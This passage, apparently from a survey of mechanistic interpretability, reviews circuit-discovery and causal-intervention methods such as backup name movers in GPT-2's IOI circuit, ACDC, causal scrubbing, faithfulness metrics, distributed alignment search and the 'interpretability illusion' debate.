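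Some of Gong and colleagues' measurements favour the dose account for IOI. The documented backups as a group added 0.57 to the logit difference before the ablation and 1.68 afterwards, and their contribution rose gradually as more name movers were removed. These results are hard to reconcile with eight inactive heads suddenly switching on. They are compatible with a negative γ and a large value of own, which would make a head support the right name in every run, but more strongly when the name movers' signal is weak.

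The dispute affects how researchers can search for compensating components. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an unused component if a researcher knows only its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. If compensation is a standing response, small changes to the signal in a working model should reveal it. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict its strength without running the model, from how closely the core's output weights matched a direction's input weights. The rank correlation between this match and the size of γ ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across models. They studied one task and chose directions with readable meanings, so it isn't known how many compensating components behave this way elsewhere.

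### Discovery methods that allow for interactions

Another approach prevents the compensation instead of looking for its source. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patch a set of components while holding some later components, which they call witnesses, at their original values. In the bottle story, this means assuming that Billy's rock misses, so the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw.

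Among the IOI heads, patching the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, and patching the backups had an effect of 0.74, so the backups appeared far more important. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over different choices of witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Path patching also blocks compensation by later heads, but it removes the effects that a head would normally have through them. Averaging over witness choices keeps some of those effects.

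The method JuntaLearner learns which sets are worth testing, because there are far too many combinations of patched sets and witnesses to test them all. It starts by patching large sets of heads, and adjusts the chance of choosing each head according to how much the behaviour degrades. The sets shrink as training continues, which helps separate the important heads from those that just happened to be in the same sets.

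They compared methods on five tasks in each of three models, scoring the resulting circuits from the smallest size upwards.

| Method | Behaviour lost when the circuit is removed | Behaviour kept when only the circuit remains | Behaviour lost, minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings tuned to each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
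| Patching heads one at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gradient estimate (attribution patching) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, the new method was barely better than patching heads individually. Its lead was larger when settings were chosen separately for each task and measure. Training on sets of heads worked better than training on single heads, but holding every eligible witness fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it reduced damage to other tasks but lowered the first two scores. The clearest practical gain was speed on the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes and patching every head took 97 minutes on the slowest task.

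The small gap in accuracy fits a point Rushing and Nanda make in defence of ablation. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they may still rank near the top even if compensation hides much of their effect. Ablation is most likely to miss components of moderate importance and those whose loss the network compensates for almost completely.

### Which joint removals to run

If ablating a component has no effect, the component may be unused or other components may be able to replace it. An experimenter can find out which by ablating it again after removing its possible substitutes. The table shows how much a score falls for five simple arrangements of two components, A and B.

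| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is unused | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B contribute separately | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A and B can replace each other | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A acts only through B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A adds 4 and B cancels three quarters of it | 1 | −3 | 1 |

Removing B alone has the same effect in the first and third rows. Once A is gone, removing B causes no drop in the first row and a drop of 4 in the third. Gong and colleagues report that, in the IOI circuit, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Their score would miss some sources of compensation, as the last row shows. A component that only cancels A has nothing left to cancel after A is removed, so its importance shrinks.

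Removing A and B together doesn't show whether B changed its behaviour when A was removed. To find out, an experimenter can remove A while holding B at its ordinary output, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads. If the score falls, B's change in output had been compensating for the loss of A, as in preemption. If the score stays up, B's ordinary output was already enough, as in overdetermination.

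Two controls make these tests more trustworthy. The first is to remove other sets of components that do similar damage, because a network that has lost several parts may become fragile in general. The second is to hold the normalisation factor at its original value. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the chance of ranking a backup above another head rose from 94.1% to 98.3%, so rescaling had made the backups harder to detect and had not created the appearance of them.

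The main obstacle is the number of possible tests. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 sets of three and about 17 million sets of four, and each set needs runs on many prompts. Testing only pairs would probably have missed much of the redundancy in the IOI circuit, because removing one name mover and one backup leaves nine other heads that can copy the name. Those eleven heads are one of about 9 quadrillion possible sets of that size.

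Starting from a known set of components avoids most of this. Gong and colleagues' method needs two measurements per candidate plus two shared ones, or 284 for the 141 candidates in their experiment. But it can find substitutes only for components already identified. Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds a set by adding whichever component makes the most difference at each step. But if two components are perfect substitutes, neither makes any difference at the first step, so the search has no basis for picking either. He therefore also recommends activating components in runs where they are normally inactive, which, like denoising, can reveal either substitute on its own.

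## Testing a whole circuit for sufficiency, necessity and size

A network has too many sets of components to test one by one, so researchers usually choose a candidate circuit and test whether it is sufficient and necessary as a whole. The most studied case in a language model is the IOI circuit.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

A model can solve the IOI task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out roughly this procedure. The table shows what the seven classes of heads do on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for".

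| Class | Heads | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Send a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
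| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The last word | Pick up that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | The last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The last word | Copy the name if the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching from each head directly to the logits to find the name movers and negative name movers. They then searched for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads pass on information from the duplicate token and induction heads, and the induction heads depend on the previous token heads.

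They also tested the role they proposed for each class of heads. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For every name mover, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on prompts that reversed one or both signals. Reversing the position signal changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. Reversing the name signal only lowered the difference to 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16.

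The circuit contains no MLPs because the researchers left all of them running. GPT-2 small could still do the task when they removed any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later MLPs together. So the 26 heads can do the task only with MLPs that the circuit doesn't include.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with an average and measured the mean logit difference. Call this F(C) for the circuit and F(M) for the full model. They proposed three criteria:

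- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: for every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should be small.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other heads such that |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| is large.

The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. This tests only sufficiency. It shows that the circuit can do most of the task when the other heads carry no information about the names, but those heads might be able to do the task too.

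The toy network from the first section shows what completeness and minimality add to faithfulness. With removed units set to 0 and x = 1, h1 alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. But it is incomplete, because if an experimenter removes h1 from both the circuit and the network, the circuit outputs 0 while the network still outputs 1 through h2. The pair h1 and h2 is complete. It is also minimal, since removing either unit changes the output once the other is gone. Adding h3 would leave the circuit faithful and complete but not minimal, because removing h3 never changes the output.

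Completeness is hard to check because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues removed random subsets and whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, and the two logit differences stayed close. They then built subsets one head at a time, always choosing the head that widened the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and they usually could not interpret them. The circuit therefore leaves out something that matters when parts of the network are missing.

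Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the model's score, even with the most favourable choice of K.

They also tested a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers and fewer duplicate token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it would score better than the full circuit on faithfulness alone. However, removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete.

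Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that would make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The experiment supports the role of duplicate detection, but it is weak evidence for the particular 26 heads, because someone could have thought of the same test without knowing the circuit.

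### Removing edges automatically

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts from the whole network and removes edges one at a time:

1. Starting at the output, choose a component and one of the edges that enter it.
2. Replace the value on that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, keeping all earlier replacements in place.
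3. Measure how far the network's predictions now are from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move on to earlier components.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 small for the "greater-than" task, in which the model reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's edges, which number about 32,000 when each head's three kinds of input are counted separately. All 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and together they covered all five types of component in it.

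Because ACDC never restores an edge it has removed, its result can depend on the order of removal. In the toy network, with x = 1 as the clean input and x = 0 as the corrupted one, ACDC would discard h3 and whichever of h1 and h2 it tested first. The remaining unit would form a circuit that is faithful and has no unnecessary units but is incomplete.

The choice of metric mattered more in practice. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated edges in the published circuits from other edges, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.869 on IOI and 0.853 on greater-than. Using each task's own metric, such as the logit difference, it scored only 0.589 and 0.461. ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers, because removing a head that works against the right answer improves the logit difference. Even with the KL divergence, it found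 them only at very small thresholds. But Conmy and colleagues note that the published circuits are an imperfect standard, since they may include needless edges and miss important ones.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared ACDC with two gradient-based methods, one of which learns a mask over components. When removed activations were replaced with zeros, both gradient-based methods could still find subnetworks in networks with reset weights that partly matched the network's output. Earlier work on masks had found the same problem using random-weight controls. ACDC seemed less prone to it.

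### Testing the explanation as well as the parts

A faithfulness test leaves the components inside the circuit untouched, so it can't check claims about their roles. If someone claimed that the duplicate token heads detect verbs, the IOI circuit would still recover 87% of the logit difference. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the claimed roles too.

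*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes causal scrubbing as replacing activations inside and outside the circuit with ones that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Suppose the explanation is that a component detects whether a number is even. The experimenter can replace its activation on 8 with its activation on 14, and the output should stay the same. If the output changes, the component must carry other information that matters, such as the size of the number.

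Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on the duplicate token and induction heads, which they believed signal a position rather than a name. Patching in these heads' outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions reduced the logit difference by less than 8% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When the patched outputs carried a different position instead, the reduction was at least 88% of that drop. Both results support the claim that the heads signal position.

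Full causal scrubbing applies such replacements separately along every path from input to output, so one component can receive different replacements on different paths. This makes the test stricter but often impractical. In GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or none in each of 12 layers, so there are about 23 trillion (13¹²) paths before counting MLPs. A vague explanation can also pass too easily. If the explanation is that a component carries everything about the prompt, the only permitted replacement is an activation from the same prompt, which changes nothing. Passing is therefore strong evidence only when the explanation implies that much of the prompt doesn't matter.

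### How the score depends on the test

The 87% figure for the IOI circuit comes from one particular way of running the test. Miller and colleagues list six choices that an experimenter has to make:

- the units of the circuit, such as layers, heads or neurons
- whether to replace a unit's whole output, single edges or entire paths
- the replacement value
- whether to intervene at every word position or only at specified ones
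- whether to put corrupted values into a clean run or clean values into a corrupted run
- whether to replace the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. The last two choices can matter even when the goal looks the same. One way to show a circuit is sufficient is to put clean values for its components into a corrupted run, but those values can affect the output through edges that the circuit leaves out. Replacing everything outside the circuit in a clean run is stricter, because information about the clean prompt can then travel only through the circuit.

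Wang and colleagues replaced the whole outputs of heads with averages, taking into account the word positions where each head was supposed to act. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, the scores rose substantially. Using values from another prompt as replacements gave lower scores than using averages, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Intervening at every word position also lowered the scores. With some combinations of these choices, the circuit scored above 100%, meaning its output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did, and with others it scored below 0%, meaning its output favored the wrong name.

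Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and word positions, so Miller and colleagues consider replacing edges at those positions the best test of the claim. The median score under this test was well over 100%, which means the circuit fails to match the model, just as a score well under 100% would.

Smaller details changed the result too. The circuit scored higher when the subject's name came first in the opening clause than when it came second, a difference that a combined average hides. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the replacement averages. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences before calculating a percentage, and calculating a percentage for each prompt before averaging gave substantially higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Averaging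 first gives 3 for both, a recovery of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 80% and 200%, which average to 140%.

The two made-up prompts also show that a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on individual prompts, which is a more serious problem. In the real data, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The extreme values probably come from dividing by a logit difference close to zero, but that doesn't explain the spread in the middle half. If the circuit overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others, a search based only on the average may select parts whose errors cancel out.

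Other circuits were just as sensitive to the choice of replacement values. In Pythia-2.8B, a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays did far worse when the replacement values came from another athlete than when they were averages. If averages replaced everything, the model should guess right about a third of the time. But values from an athlete in a different sport carry information about a wrong answer, and accuracy under that test was 0%. The original study was meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to describe the whole computation, so the result doesn't refute its claim.

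### A compiled transformer with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the right circuit in a trained model, so a low score could reflect a bad circuit or a bad test. Tracr, a tool Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, avoids this ambiguity by compiling a short program into the weights of a small transformer, which then carries out exactly that program.

One such program reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. One edge runs directly from the input to the attention head in the second layer, and the head uses it only to get each letter's position. Miller and colleagues asked whether this edge belongs to the circuit.

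Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the replacement value. If an experimenter replaces the edge's value with zero, the position information disappears and the program breaks, so the edge belongs. If the replacement comes from another sequence, the letters change but the position information doesn't, so the output stays the same and the edge doesn't belong.

This explains why ACDC's results depended on the replacement values when Conmy and colleagues tested it on this program and on another that reverses a sequence. ACDC scored 0.679 and 0.200 with values from other sequences, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing, but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros. Conmy and colleagues had compared both sets of results with the correct circuits for zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuits for values from other sequences, and adapted the other two methods to score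 edges, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a correct circuit requires specifying a test as well as a set of prompts. A researcher has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. For IOI, they recommend zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and averages if it should cover only the choice between the names. Both answers for the compiled program are exact and the difference is easy to state, so the choice of circuit isn't arbitrary. But a comparison between two circuits, or between a search method and an answer key, means little if each used a different replacement value.

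### Strict tests and random circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing what a random circuit would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the usual criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two were the compiled programs, two were the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and the last two came from small attention-only transformers. Of the last two, the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, and the induction circuit continues a repeated phrase, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

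A circuit passes each of three strict tests unless the data give significant evidence against it:

- Equivalence: on each prompt, see whether the circuit or the full model does better at the task. The circuit should win about half the time, within a margin of 10 percentage points.
- Independence: remove the circuit and score what is left on each prompt. These scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. This is a strict form of necessity, since any remaining relationship means that information about the task has survived.
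- Minimality: remove each edge in turn and measure the change. To learn how much a useless edge changes the score, add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those. Every real edge should matter more than 90% of the added ones.

Both compiled circuits pass all three tests. They pass equivalence by design, because their output is identical to the full model's and so neither can outperform the other. The table gives the results for the trained models, including a more lenient necessity test of whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random set of edges of the same size.

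| Test | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (how often the circuit wins) | Fails (3%) | Fails (24%) | Fails (7%) | Fails (10%) |
| Independence | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Minimality | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| More damage than random edges from outside the circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More damage than random edges from the whole model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

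The equivalence test is strict because it counts how often the model outscores the circuit and ignores the margin. A circuit that recovered 99% of the model's score on every prompt would fail, because it would score lower every time. The failures therefore show that the circuits are consistently worse than the models, but not how much worse.

Passing the independence test means only that Shi and colleagues found no significant relationship, and they did not study how often the test misses one. Their measure of dependence rounded to 0.001 for all three circuits (induction, IOI and docstring), so the induction circuit's pass doesn't show that much less information survived its removal than survived removal of the other two.

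The minimality result for the docstring circuit is also uncertain. According to the paper's main text, the circuit passes the test. But according to an appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits pass, and fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the random ones.

The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about 50% of the greater-than edges and 20% of the IOI edges without making the circuit less faithful. For IOI, faithfulness went up and down as they removed more, perhaps because some heads make the right answer less likely. So even circuits that people spent months describing by hand can contain many edges that make no difference by this measure.

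Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones of increasing size. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. This is strong evidence that the circuits' faithfulness is not due to chance. But outperforming random circuits is a weak standard for a good explanation, because a random circuit can fail by missing a single essential edge.

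One result casts doubt on removal as a measure of a circuit's quality. For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the whole model when the replacement values came from matched prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage partly reflects which replacement prompts are used.

### A circuit for animacy

In July 2026, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle combined several of these tests in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They looked for a circuit that detects whether a sentence should continue with a living thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". They studied GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their score was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of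 a similar number of nouns for inanimate things.

The models gave the right preference on both sentences of a pair 45 to 50% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Punzo and colleagues used only the pairs the models got right, so the circuits can't explain why the models often fail. They ranked edges with a refined form of attribution patching that combines gradients from several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. For each model, they then chose the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovered at least 85% of the difference in score between the two sentences.

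This took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Random circuits of the same size recovered almost nothing. Repeating the search with different samples of sentences gave nearly the same circuits. But Punzo and colleagues describe testing sufficiency by putting the circuit's clean values into a run on the corrupted sentence, which is the more lenient of the two methods.

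To test necessity, they removed edges from the full model in rank order. Removing just the top 20 reduced the recovered difference to below 10% in every model, while removing random sets of 20 edges did much less damage. One of the highest-ranked edges runs from the input to the first MLP. Changing what this MLP receives is almost the same as changing the verb, so it is unsurprising that the task depends on this edge, and other tasks that depend on the verb probably would too. The random controls show that the top 20 edges matter more for animacy than other edges do, but they don't test whether those edges matter more for animacy than for other tasks.

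Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup circuit by removing first the core edges and then the whole circuit, and running the search again on what was left. They found no strong replacement. This is a useful check for a separate route through the network, but it could miss backups like those for the name movers. Those backups take over only the last step and still need the earlier steps, which this procedure would also have removed.

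Finally, they tested whether each circuit worked on related tasks. They used passive sentences from an existing set of grammar tests, sentences whose possible answers were named people and things instead of common nouns, and sentences with both changes. The table shows how often the circuit preferred the right kind of answer, with the full model's result in brackets.

| Model | New sentences | Named answers | Both |
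|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

With both changes, every full model still did well, but the circuits did poorly. Qwen's circuit, by far the smallest, also failed on new sentences alone. Punzo and colleagues concluded that the circuits capture part of how the models handle animacy but remain tied to the sentences and answers used to find them. When they searched for new circuits using the named answers, each new circuit and its original had in common only about 40 to 70% of the edges found in either.

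## Intervening on directions inside an activation

A head or MLP can carry more than one signal. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, for example, carry signals for both the repeated name and its position. A researcher can change one signal and keep the other by replacing only part of an activation.

A property may correspond to a direction in the space of activations that matches no single neuron, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated properties and the same property often affects many neurons.

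*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units, h1 and h2, hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. If the network stores the two inputs separately, then copying the stored first input from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the answer from false to true.

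| Run | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Input (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| (0, 1) with h1 copied from (1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| (0, 1) with the first unrotated coordinate copied from (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Copying h1 fails because h1 mixes both inputs. If the researcher first undoes the rotation, the two coordinates equal the two inputs, and copying the first coordinate works. Patching only neurons would therefore have led the researcher to reject a correct hypothesis.

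### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues proposed, learns it:

1. Write the hypothesis as a short algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether the repeated name came first or second.
2. Take pairs of inputs, a base and a source. Use the algorithm to work out what the answer on the base would be if the variable had its value from the source.
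3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the two activations at a chosen layer, copy some of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the rest of the network run.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network gives the predicted answer more often. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. On new pairs, measure how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. This share is called interchange intervention accuracy.

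When only one coordinate changes hands, the new activation is

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

where v is a direction of length 1. The base activation keeps everything except its position along v, which it takes from the source. A linear probe also learns a direction, but it looks for one that predicts a property, whereas DAS looks for one that changes the output.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of items and reports whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. DAS found separate subspaces (sets of directions) for the two comparisons, with 100% accuracy. It also scored 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another when they differed in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". Here the hypothesised variable was whether the first word entails the second. But when the researchers examined the subspace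 further, they found that it held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps the relation, so perfect accuracy is consistent with both accounts.

Later versions of the method automate more of the search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to copy. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), another version trains a second network to choose where in the model to intervene.

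### A direction the network never uses

Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for a direction where an intervention changes the output as predicted, whatever the reason for the change. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that DAS can find a direction the network does not use.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (a, b). The first is +1 or −1 depending on the input, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every input, but later layers would respond if it took another value. Patching a alone changes nothing that matters, and patching b alone replaces 0 with 0. Now patch along the direction (1, 1)/√2, from an input with a = +1 into one with a = −1. The two activations lie at 1/√2 and −1/√2 along this direction, a difference of √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1):

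(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. The direction correlates with the input because of a and influences the output because of b, but in an ordinary run nothing connects the two. Makelov and colleagues call a "disconnected", b "dormant", and the apparent discovery an "interpretability illusion". Patching the whole activation would reveal the problem, because it turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

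An MLP can have many disconnected directions, meaning directions in its neurons' activity that have no effect on its output. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity are disconnected. Activity along those dimensions can still vary with the input.

### Name order and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this problem in the IOI task. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause. They trained directions to make the model behave as if the order were reversed, and so prefer the wrong name. They trained one direction in the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. They trained the other in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute significantly.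 The test prompts had different names, objects, places and sentence templates from the training prompts.

| What they patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
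| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A share above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average, and a negative share means the patch increased the right name's lead. For the residual stream, any part of the activation with no direct effect on where the name movers attend counted as disconnected.

The MLP results match the worked example. Patching along one direction removed almost half the logit difference, although patching the entire activation removed none, and most of the effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It was also close to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. So DAS found a direction that the model uses when it was applied in the residual stream.

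They then replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, searched again, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Since a random MLP has learned nothing about names, this is the best evidence that the original direction did not reflect anything the MLP had learned to do.

They repeated the experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL, learning one direction for each pair of facts. Patching along this direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that a closely related intervention on one direction produces nearly the same change as a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part, that intervention raised the false answer's probability by less than 0.1% of the largest possible rise. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found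 that ROME works in layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact. If most MLPs in the middle of the model contain such a direction, an edit can succeed there whether or not the layer stores the fact.

### Are these cases illusions?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" and regard the findings as facts about the geometry of activations. Nothing stops real inputs from producing activations that extend into the dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a direction that the network does use will often have a disconnected part.

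Their example comes from a toy network in the original paper. The network turns an input x into three hidden units (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 5 along the full direction, but 1.8 along only the part that affects the output. The third unit would therefore count as an illusion under the test of removing the disconnected part.

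The number 1.8 depends on using the readable part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length 1, as the original experiments did, would make the apparent illusion larger, but patching with the rescaled direction gives 5, the full effect. The misleading direction, the sum of the first two units, also gives 5 after the same treatment. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network with a single output. It could still be useful in an MLP with 768 outputs, where the readable part can point in many directions, but Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part is not a fault in itself.

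They also object to measuring success by the drop in logit difference. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything, since DAS studies routinely report much higher accuracy. The logit difference can fall by half without any visible change in behaviour, for instance if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the logit difference in that example is close to zero, while the model's average on IOI was about 3.5. Removing 46.7% of that lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size matters because several components usually contribute to one signal, and three with such an effect would together change the answer.

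The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. A direction trained on one pair of facts only has to make the model give the source's answer, and many directions could do that. Wu and colleagues say researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on others, and they expect these directions to fail on new facts. The results on facts therefore show how easy it is to find an effective direction for one pair, but they provide little evidence about DAS when used as its developers recommend.

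When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they got nearly the same results. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 had an accuracy of about 70%, one in the output of that layer's attention heads had 48%, and one in the MLP had about 4%. No single head exceeded 0%, which suggests that the heads carry the name order jointly. The two groups agree that the model does not handle name order in the MLP, but they disagree about whether a direction that works only under intervention is a mistake or a discovery about what the network could do.

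Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might instead contain two directions that both carry the name order and whose effects cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them. They consider this unlikely because it would have to hold for nearly every MLP between two components that communicate, and because random weights give the same result. The choice between the two descriptions matters little for a claim about a circuit, since on either one the MLP as a whole does not supply the signal in an ordinary run. Their results show that changing the output by patching a direction is not enough to establish that the network normally uses that direction. How often careful DAS studies make this mistake remains unknown, and the IOI case suggests that low accuracy would often have revealed it.

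### Alignment maps of unlimited complexity

DAS uses a rotation, so it can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions. Networks may store some variables in other ways, such as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for numbers. The obvious remedy is to replace the rotation with any reversible function, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test empty. With no limit on the function, called the alignment map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

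- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

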